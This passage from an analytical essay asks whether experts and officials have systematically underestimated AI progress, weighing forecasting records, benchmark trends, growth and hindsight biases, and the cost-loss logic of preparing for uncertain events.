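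The 2016 survey is the most important exception, because the researchers gave dates for all 32 milestones before anyone knew which would be surprising. Their dates were too late for language and too early for robots. All 32 questions concerned capability, so the distinction between capability and deployment cannot explain why they erred in opposite directions.

Forecasters also overestimated progress on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the best score rose from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of that year. The actual score was 74.5 percent, according to the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The group put overall progress at about 65 percent of the pace it had predicted, and raised that estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026. Faulty questions probably did not hold the scores down. Epoch AI's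 *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* estimates that only 5 to 10 percent of the questions are flawed, and the models it tested had collectively solved 87 percent.

The clearest exception for deployment is the revenue of the leading AI companies, which grew much faster in 2025 than even AI Digest's enthusiastic respondents expected. Watson is a different kind of exception, because the problem was that IBM overestimated what the system could do, not that hospitals were slow to adopt a system that worked.

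The deployment cases may be better separated by how much harm a mistake can do and whose approval is needed. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft can read it and throw it away, and needs nobody's approval to try. A driverless car or a scan-reading program has to avoid rare errors that could kill someone, and its developer has to satisfy regulators and insurers. These differences would explain why revenue and ChatGPT's audience grew faster than expected while driverless cars and automated radiology came late. But this explanation is fitted to a handful of known outcomes, so it needs testing on new ones.

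### Corrections for earlier hype

The White House's science council cited a failed 1957 prediction about chess, the Lords committee recalled the AI winters, and one team in the 2022 tournament weighed recent progress against some 75 years of failed optimism. Assessors who know this history may lower their forecasts too far in trying to avoid repeating it.

Some assessors gave the history as a reason, which is direct evidence for this explanation. But they applied the lesson unevenly. JASON and the Stanford panel were confident about self-driving cars, although General Motors had exhibited a vision of automated highways in 1939. Clean energy also has a history of hype, yet the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture while underestimating AI.

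A correction for hype also cannot explain much of the low forecasts in the 2021 benchmark contest, because participants expected the best MATH score to almost double in a year. It probably did lower forecasts of general AI, because forecasters had decades of disappointment to correct for. It could also explain why some people dismissed driverless taxis after the missed deadlines of 2020.

### The present level and the rate of change

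Another possibility is that assessors looked at what AI could do and paid too little attention to how fast it was improving. People are bad at accounting for growth even when they know the rate. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 Swiss university students to imagine a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and to guess, without a calculator, how many there would be after 30 days. Half received the daily growth rate, and the others received the doubling time, which gives the same information.

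| Growth | Correct answer | Median guess, given the growth rate | Median guess, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day (doubling in 8 days) | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 26% a day (doubling in 3 days) | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |

If the first day's 26 percent increase were repeated as the same number of cases every day, the total would be about 8,600, so the median guess of 15,000 was closer to that figure than to the correct answer. Ninety percent of the students who knew the growth rate guessed too low, compared with 67 percent of those who knew the doubling time. Knowing about the error did not prevent it, since more than 80 percent of each group believed that most other participants had guessed too low.

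One model that Schonger and Sele describe measures the error with a single number, β:

perceived size after t days = κ(1 + ρ)^(βt)

Here κ is the starting number, ρ is the daily growth rate, and β is 1 for someone who judges growth correctly. The median guess of 15,000 implies a β of about 0.39, and the guess of 256,000 implies about 0.80. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 35-fold in three years. An official with a β of 0.39 would expect it to grow about fourfold, and one with a β of 0.80 about 17-fold.

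Other experiments had similar results. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7 percent. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites evidence of the same error in people with advanced mathematical training. Scientists have been criticized for relying too heavily on a classic experiment from the 1970s, which Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, considers flawed, but the Swiss results do not depend on that experiment.

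Neglect of growth fits the official documents fairly well. JASON, for example, judged general AI by what was visible in 2017 and did not foresee how much larger training runs would become.

This explanation fits the professional forecasters less well, because they had calculators and past scores, and in 2021 they missed a sudden jump rather than steady growth. General Motors' president made the opposite mistake by relying too much on the recent rate of progress in self-driving cars.

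Forecasters who deliberately extend the trend sometimes still underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the estimates he made in March 2025 by extending trends in AI's abilities to the end of 2026 were too low, because progress had sped up. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, is more positive about the method, and attributes the best forecasting records on capability to trusting such trends even when the results sounded like science fiction. One example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario from 2021 that predicted chatbots, then agents, and a training run of about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024. Its political forecasts mostly failed. People still read the scenario because so much of it came true, so it is weak evidence that the method usually works.

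### The incentives of founders and committees

A founder who promises a product soon can attract customers and investors, and may face few consequences if it arrives late. A committee that predicts a revolution looks foolish if it doesn't happen, while few people will blame it for carefully describing the present. These pressures should make founders too optimistic and committees too cautious.

In much of the record, as here, Tesla, Lyft, the carmakers and IBM promised too much, while the International AI Safety Report was cautious about the future. Todd finds a similar ranking in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

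But incentives don't explain several of the errors, including JASON's and the Stanford panel's excessive optimism about self-driving cars. Forecasters who were paid more for accuracy still underestimated the language and mathematics scores. AI company leaders had as much reason to exaggerate as carmakers did, yet they were wrong by months while the carmakers were wrong by years. The difficulty of automating driving probably explains most of that difference, and salesmanship probably explains the confident tone and some of the error.

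### Separate tasks and a common method

The official documents of 2016 to 2021 mostly treated AI as a collection of tools, each built for its own task. An official who held this view could forecast steady progress on every task and still not foresee one model that would do many of them.

This explains the official misses better than the other explanations do, and it also helps explain the survey results. Most of the milestones that arrived surprisingly early by 2023 involved language or code, and language models brought them within reach together. After ChatGPT's release, respondents brought forward their date for AI writing a bestseller but not for AI proving publishable theorems, so they may still have been treating tasks as separate.

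IBM assumed that Watson's method, which had won a quiz show, would carry over to cancer care. It did not, so nobody could have relied on a rule that successful methods spread. In 2016 the history of AI supported the view that each task needed its own method, but GPT and BERT in 2018 and GPT-3 in 2020 added evidence against it. The criticism is therefore weak against the White House, moderate against the Lords and the Commission's 2018 plan, and strong against the draft AI Act.

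### Selection, hindsight and shared causes

A reviewer can reach almost any verdict by choosing which cases to include. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that AI capabilities have "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". Their examples are the MATH and MMLU results, the 2022 survey of researchers, and the sudden gains of OpenAI's o3 model, all cases in which progress was faster than people expected. They also count Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 as underestimates, although the MATH score was below his median forecast and the MMLU score was only moderately above it.

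AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", gives the opposite impression. By September 2026, it had settled five predictions. The prediction of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 came true, but the other four, including Hinton's about radiologists, were overestimates. The selection of cases affects both impressions, since loud predictions tend to be bold and will include many overestimates, while a list of surprising breakthroughs will include many underestimates.

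Sets of questions written before anyone knew the answers are better evidence. Prieto analyzed 69 such questions and found no overall bias, though forecasters underestimated benchmark results. He also found no bias in 34 resolved questions from an earlier Metaculus series, begun in late 2019. A July 2021 analysis he cites covered 64 AI questions and found weak, inconclusive signs that people had expected faster progress than occurred. When forecasts in Prieto's own set were too optimistic, they were often far off, with the result more likely to fall in the lowest tenth of the predicted range than between that tenth and the median.

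Several of the nine cases are well known because someone was badly wrong, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were random and independent, six underestimates in eight errors would be weak evidence of bias, because unbiased assessors would produce at least that many about 14 percent of the time.

Hindsight makes the misses look worse than they were. In a chapter published by the CIA (1999), the analyst Richards Heuer describes an experiment in which people read a 150-word account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. Across 2,188 such estimates, believing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the probability people assigned to it, and asking them to ignore what they knew made little difference. Most of the evidence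 comes from students, though Heuer's own small test on intelligence analysts suggested the same effect.

Heuer's remedy is to ask whether the opposite outcome would also have seemed predictable. If the best MATH score had stayed near 7 percent in June 2022, critics could have cited the slow gains from larger models and called the result obvious. The forecasters' low median was therefore easier to defend than their near certainty that the score would stay below 20 percent. The European Commission's draft is harder to defend by this test, because even if ChatGPT had never appeared, companies would still have been selling products built on GPT-3, which the draft fitted badly.

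The errors also have a common cause. Nearly all the underestimates, from the White House report to the 2022 tournament, depend on the rise of large language models. Epoch AI found that scores on several benchmarks move together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

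If r, the average correlation between the errors, were 0.5 (a figure chosen only for illustration), the six cases of underestimation would provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones. Language models were the most important development of the decade, so missing them was a serious failure. But one failure repeated in six places is weak evidence of how the same assessors would do on a different technology.

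### How much of the charge survives

The evidence supports a narrow claim of continuity bias, not the claim that experts always underestimate AI. In 2021 and 2022, forecasters put scores in language and mathematics too low and were far too confident in their ranges. This is the firmest finding because they gave numbers in advance and several groups made the same error. Forecasts for 2025 were much closer, but early results for 2026 are again ahead of many forecasts, so it is too soon to say the bias has gone.

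The charge of continuity bias against officials is strongest for their assumption that AI would remain a collection of separate tools. Not all of their omissions show this bias, and it is too early to tell whether the White House's forecast about general AI does.

If JASON's errors about general AI and about self-driving cars both count as continuity bias, so would almost any wrong forecast, since every forecaster expects something to stay the same. Calling an error continuity bias explains it only if the critic can say which quantity or assumption the forecaster expected to continue, ideally before the outcome is known. The case of the draft AI Act comes closest to meeting that standard, because researchers at Cambridge and Valencia identified the draft's faulty assumption in writing more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

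## Whether forecasts of continuity are right on average

Expecting continuity could still be a good policy for officials and experts, despite every miss in the record. The argument is that most things do not change abruptly and many predicted revolutions do not happen, so a forecaster who expects continuity will be right far more often than wrong. Research on politics, technology and AI supports this argument, though some of the best-known evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests.

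### The record outside AI

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the most thorough test. For about twenty years from the mid-1980s, Tetlock asked 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics how likely it was that something would stay about the same, increase or decrease. He compared their roughly 82,000 probability estimates with simple rules, such as assuming that the recent trend would continue. The experts did slightly better than giving every outcome the same probability, but worse than the rules. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat such rules. Tetlock's test is limited because the three outcomes are so broad that a slight decline and a collapse can both count as a decrease.

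AI Impacts searched the history of technology for abrupt jumps and measured each by how many years the same progress would have taken on the earlier trend. Across nearly 40 trends, such as the length of bridges and the power of explosives, it found ten jumps of more than a century, including a jump of thousands of years from the atomic bomb. Many of the trends ran for a very long time, so the chance of such a jump in any one year is small. The researchers also looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably even rarer in technology in general.

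Carrie Mullins and her colleagues at the Tauri Group, whose review the White House council cited in 2016, collected old technology forecasts, restated them as events with dates, and checked what had happened. In a 2013 paper on several hundred of these forecasts, they found that only method and time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods predicted timing more accurately than expert opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too late as too early, which is evidence against a general bias toward either continuity or hype.

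In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to AI. They reason from how earlier technologies spread and offer no forecasting test. Inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them and reorganizing work around them are separate steps, and the last is usually the slowest. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that generative AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of American working hours in 2024, when about 40 percent of adults had used it. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their argument allows for very fast progress in capability, so proofs of famous conjectures do not refute it. Radiology and driverless cars fit the argument well,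 but AI companies' revenue growth fits it less well.

### Twenty years away

The most quoted evidence about AI itself comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed had put it about as far ahead as the rest. These results seemed to show that people had been predicting human-level AI in about 20 years for the past 60 years, and that experts knew no more than anyone else about when it would arrive.

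The claim about specialists rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how people arrived at their dates, so Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared as both experts and non-experts. They agreed with her, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by type of predictor:

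| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Futurists and people working on general AI are much more likely than other AI researchers to say that human-level AI is "about 20 years" away. Published dates probably also exaggerate the field's past optimism. When Donald Michie polled computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but the database of predictions apparently counted his whole poll as one prediction.

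Forecasters can keep pushing back a predicted date without reasoning badly. Suppose human-level AI has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving each year. The chance of waiting more than 20 years is then 0.966²⁰, or about one half, so "20 years" is the correct median forecast every year until it arrives. The chance of waiting more than 60 years is 12.5 percent, so a wait that long should lower confidence in the forecast but would be far from refuting it.

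*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five famous claims, from the proposal for the 1956 conference that founded the field to Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts. It concluded that experts tend to be overconfident and that models do better than expert judgment. This agrees with Tetlock's result and is a better reason to widen forecast ranges than to predict later dates.

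### Booms, winters and the hype cycle

There have been only two big AI winters, too few to show that winters come regularly, though people who expect another often speak as if they do. Funding fell in the mid-1970s, after a critical report to the British government and cuts by the American military. It fell again in the late 1980s, when companies lost interest in expert systems and the special computers that ran them. The present boom, which began around 2012, has already lasted longer than the interval between those two slumps. Progress can also continue during a winter. Chess programs kept improving through the second one and beat the world champion in 1997.

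The consulting firm Gartner has popularized a more general version of this idea. In its hype cycle, a new technology rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs to steady usefulness. Michael Mullany, an investor, checked Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Of the more than 200 technologies on the charts, only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, had moved along the curve even roughly in order. More than 50 appeared for only one year. The Economist did a similar check in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough never recover. Both checks favored Gartner because they relied on its own judgments of where each technology stood.

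Calling something a hype cycle does little to predict what will happen next. Gartner placed generative AI in the "trough of disillusionment" in 2025, when the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold. Gartner means the curve to describe expectations, so the revenue growth does not strictly contradict it, but an investor who used the curve to forecast demand would have been badly wrong.

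### Right on average, wrong about the large changes

The broad comparisons by Tetlock and AI Impacts support continuity better than the hype cycle does, but an average can hide the cases people care about most. Suppose four forecasters each answer the same 100 questions about whether a large change will happen within a year, and it happens in five cases.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Brier score | Chance given to the five changes |
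|---|---|---|---|
| No-change rule | 0% for everything | 0.050 | 0% |
| Cautious | 5% for everything | 0.048 | 5% |
| Selective | 40% for ten questions, 1% for the rest | 0.034 | 40% for four, 1% for one |
| Alarmist | 50% for thirty questions, 0% for the rest | 0.075 | 50% |

The no-change rule is right 95 percent of the time and misses all five changes. It still gets a better score than the alarmist, who gave every one of them an even chance. The selective forecaster beats both, but only by knowing which questions were likely to produce a change, and most of Tetlock's experts had no such skill. (Whether the alarmist's warnings are worth the false alarms depends on what each error costs, which the next section takes up.)

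A forecaster who expects continuity in AI can assume that the trend will continue rather than that nothing will change. On test scores, extending the trend has usually been more accurate. For the MATH score of June 2023, a no-change forecast was 19 points too low, while Steinhardt's trend estimate was 15 points too high. When METR's time horizon later grew almost sevenfold in a year, a no-change forecast would have been too low by that same factor, and a forecast of doubling every seven months would have been too low by a factor of two. Extending the trend was more accurate in both cases, but its errors were still large.

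### When the trend breaks

A trend forecast fails when the rate of change itself changes. The most striking recent example concerns pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in a text that was not in the training data, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values are better.

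In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the old line from February to November would have expected a fall of 0.017. The new line gives a fall of 0.117, which is more than the total fall from 2022 to the break. On AI Impacts' scale, that is about five years of progress at the earlier rate in nine months. This is far smaller than the century-sized jumps in AI Impacts' collection, but large enough to make a forecast of continuity badly wrong.

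The size of the break is uncertain. METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI's sample was small and that after GPT-4 the company changed how its models divide text into tokens.

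There may also be an ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then applied two years of research all at once. If so, the slow years were the anomaly, and the average rate since 2022, between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, may be a better guide than either line.

It is harder to say what the break means for capability, because loss and capability have not moved together. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three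 years later. An analyst who tracked only loss would have reported stagnation in the years when AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier break in measures of capability. Three of four measures sped up to two to three times their previous rate when reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on coding problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a single steady trend. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 and continued since, that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. On this view, the two apparent accelerations of the industry were one change that reached two companies at different times.

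According to Techkoll, OpenAI's loss broke trend in 2026, but Epoch AI's and METR's capability indexes did not. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, and that they can improve at this while loss barely changes. Until someone tests this hypothesis, a break in loss is poor evidence of an equal break in what models can do.

Growth in METR's time horizon has also sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes a doubling time of about 3.5 months, compared with seven months for the older trend. At that pace, a forecast based on the old rate would be too low by a factor of about three after one year. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in February that METR's data fit an S-curve already past its inflection point, which would mean that growth had begun to slow. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than double the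 previous best, though very uncertain. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so a good fit to past data isn't enough to tell which of the two growth will follow.

### How few systems have comparable data

To predict when a trend will change, forecasters need to know what drives it, and the public data are sparse. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the record for 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. A forecaster who treats the missing figures as random would therefore ignore the newest and most important models.

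The audit also relies heavily on one source, METR's program, which supplied 52 of the 71 measurements. Costa calculates that the whole set was equivalent to fewer than two equally used sources. Any error in METR's method would affect most of the evidence.

Tests also change or become too easy. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, so a long trend has to combine several tests. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions of its task set. On a logarithmic scale, scores rose 1.206 times as steeply on the new version. A doubling on the old version was about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, so a doubling time of seven months would become 5.8 months (95 percent interval about 5.0 to 6.9) with no change in the models. Anyone who joins the two series without correcting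 for this will see some acceleration that did not happen.

METR's trend has held up better against the objection that its estimates of how long people need for each task are rough. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for that uncertainty and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in the human times could, however, shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time too.

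### Steady scores and uneven usefulness

Even a well-measured score can rise steadily while usefulness barely changes at first and then jumps. Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A system that gets each step right 70 percent of the time completes about 3 percent of jobs. At 80 percent it completes 11 percent, at 90 percent it completes 35 percent, and at 100 percent it completes them all. The last ten-point gain in the score adds more completed jobs than the first two combined.

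The unit of measurement can mislead in a similar way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time across that range would conceal an increase in the real pace of improvement.

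Tests also leave out much of what users want. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. The blog Entropic Thoughts then compared ways of predicting the rate at which maintainers would accept such work, leaving out one data point at a time and predicting it from the rest. A constant rate had a Brier score of 0.0100 and a rising trend 0.0129, so the no-change forecast was more accurate. The difference is small, as typical errors were about 10 and 11 percentage points, and it does not show that usefulness had stopped improving.

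These findings count less against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument than against the hype cycle, because their argument doesn't depend on capability progress slowing down. It does assume that institutions are the main source of delay, but some of the delay so far has come from systems that were too unreliable to use, and reliability is a capability that can improve quickly.

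## Which error costs more

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI met the standard, so both groups scored badly. But an official deciding whether to prepare for AI that good at reasoning could have had a sound reason to act on the specialists' forecast rather than the superforecasters'. That depends on how much harm would come from failing to prepare compared with preparing unnecessarily, which a Brier score doesn't measure.

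### When a small chance justifies preparing

Suppose that preparing for an event costs C, and that the event causes a loss of L if nobody has prepared. An official who prepares pays C whatever happens. One who does not prepare pays L if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. If the event has probability p, the expected cost of not preparing is pL, so preparing is cheaper on average when:

pL > C, or p > C/L

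The costs in these examples are invented. If preparing costs one twentieth of the loss it prevents, the threshold for preparing is 5 percent. An official who trusted the specialists would prepare, and one who trusted the superforecasters would not, although both groups thought an Olympiad gold very unlikely. If preparing cost one hundredth of the loss, both officials would prepare, and if it cost one fifth, neither would. A disagreement between forecasters affects the decision only when the threshold lies between their estimates.

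Most preparations prevent only part of the loss. If they prevent a share s of it, the threshold rises to C/(sL). If s is one half, the 5 percent threshold becomes 10 percent, and neither official should prepare. People who want action therefore have to show both that the danger is real and that the measure works.

Meteorologists have used this model for about a century. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson collects estimates of C/L from real decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. In all of these cases, it pays to act on forecasts that are usually false alarms. Governments have no comparable figures for most AI policies.

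Richardson also explains why the most accurate forecaster may not be the most useful one. A skill score based on the Brier score gives the average benefit to users whose cost ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but real ratios are mostly near the low end. The four imaginary forecasters in the previous section, who each judged 100 possible changes of which five happened, show how much this can matter. Here each acts on their own probabilities, and preparing for one change costs one unit:

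| Forecaster | Brier score | Total cost if L = 10 | If L = 20 | If L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change rule | 0.050 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Cautious (5% for everything) | 0.048 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Selective | 0.034 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Alarmist | 0.075 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The alarmist has the worst Brier score but ties for the lowest cost when the loss is 20 times the cost of preparing (L = 20), and has the lowest cost outright at L = 40. The 25 false alarms were worth it only because the alarmist's 30 warnings included all five real changes. Someone who issued 30 warnings at random would catch 1.5 of the five on average, and at L = 20 their average cost would be 100 units, the same as for someone who never prepared.

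### How high to plan

Often the decision is about an amount, such as how many people an agency should hire to test AI models. Let u be the cost of each unit by which the plan is too low, and o the cost of each unit by which it is too high. Adding one more unit to the plan saves u if the outcome turns out to be higher, and wastes o if it does not. It pays to keep adding until the chance that the outcome will be no higher than the plan reaches:

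u / (u + o)

Let u be the cost per unit of planning too low and o the cost per unit of planning too high. The agency should plan for the percentile of its forecast given by u/(u + o). If u is four times o, this is 4/5, or the 80th percentile. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) shows that this is the same as applying the threshold rule separately to each extra unit. If a unit of protection costs C and a unit of shortfall costs L, the agency should add protection as long as the chance of needing the next unit is greater than C/L. In this case u is L − C and o is C, so the right percentile is 1 − C/L.

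Suppose an agency's median forecast is 1,000 reports of software flaws a month, and its 80th percentile is 1,800. With these costs, it should hire enough people to handle 1,800, and some of them will have little to do in about four months out of five. The forecast could be well calibrated, and an auditor might still conclude that the agency had overestimated the problem.

The percentile rule works only if the forecaster's range is wide enough to reflect the real uncertainty. An official who planned for the 80th percentile of the Hypermind forecasters' 2021 prediction for the MATH benchmark would have prepared for a score below 20 percent, but the actual score was 50.3 percent. For planning, the forecasters' narrow range was a bigger problem than their low median.

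A published number is also hard to interpret unless the forecaster explains what it represents. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset price and three people predicting it. A statistician knew exactly how the price behaved, an optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on average absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist won when the error was measured relative to the forecast. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast should specify either the scoring method or the statistic wanted, such as the median. Nobody specified either for most of the launch dates carmakers announced. If an executive's date was the earliest plausible one rather than a median, missing it is better evidence of how the company chose to present the executive's beliefs than of the beliefs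 themselves.

### What expecting too little has cost

The draft AI Act omitted general-purpose models, so the EU had to add rules for them during negotiations. It could not enforce those rules until about six years after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. The omission probably caused only a small part of this delay, since the high-risk rules were in the draft from the start and still do not apply. But it led lawmakers to settle some of the most technical parts of the law late and under pressure.

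Software security is a clearer case. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of known flaws, but at that rate, doubling the total also doubles the number of exploited flaws to defend against. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any full year before 2026 (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026).

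Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, with 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Forecasters had underestimated AI's hacking ability in 2025, and a better forecast would have given software makers a reason to hire and train people earlier. It would not have solved the whole problem, because volunteers maintain much of the world's software and may lack the money to act on any forecast. The surge in discovered flaws is partly good news, since defenders can only fix a flaw once somebody has found it.

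### What expecting too much has cost

The largest documented losses from optimism about AI are in self-driving cars, where General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo. These sums overstate the loss to society because most of the money belonged to shareholders who had chosen the risk, and some of it paid for engineering knowledge that other companies later used. Waymo also spent heavily for years without a product, but that spending no longer looks wasteful.

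Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists could have done more harm to the public if hospitals had followed it. Training a radiologist takes about five years in Britain, so a place cut in 2017 would have meant one fewer consultant from 2022, in the middle of a shortage. Sit and colleagues (2020) surveyed 484 British medical students and found that 49 percent were less likely to consider radiology because of AI. But the number of radiologists depends on training places, and British radiology still has far more applicants than places, so fear of AI probably changed who applied more than how many people qualified.

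The harm from premature AI rules is harder to document, because few of them have been in force for long. The EU postponed its high-risk rules only months before their original date of August 2026, so companies that had paid to meet that date had prepared too early. There is better evidence about the EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 websites around that time. Within a week, the sites were using 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the largest ones, such as Google's and Facebook's, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. Strict rules can therefore favor big companies, at least temporarily. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

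### False alarms

False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the threshold rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who spend an hour running to the flock lose $60 worth of work, and a wolf that kills three sheep costs them $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. Up to 90 percent of his warnings could then be false, but the villagers stopped listening when about 67 percent were.

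If only a share q of people act on a warning, the expected cost of giving one is:

qC + (1 − q)pL

If q is constant, the best threshold is still C/L. If q falls as false alarms become more common, it is better to warn less often. In the simplest version of the model, where all forecast probabilities are equally common and q equals the warning threshold, the best threshold is 1/√3, or 58 percent, when C is very small relative to L. Britain's weather service used a similar threshold, 60 percent, for early warnings of severe weather.

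This adjustment matters less for the AI events that worry people most. When a precaution costs 1 percent of the loss it is meant to prevent and people are moderately intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold from 1 percent to about 30 percent can cut the expected cost by more than half. But when high-probability forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, adjusting the threshold saves less than 5 percent, because hardly any forecast gives a high enough probability to persuade them. Roulston and Smith also say that researchers poorly understand the link between false alarms and compliance.

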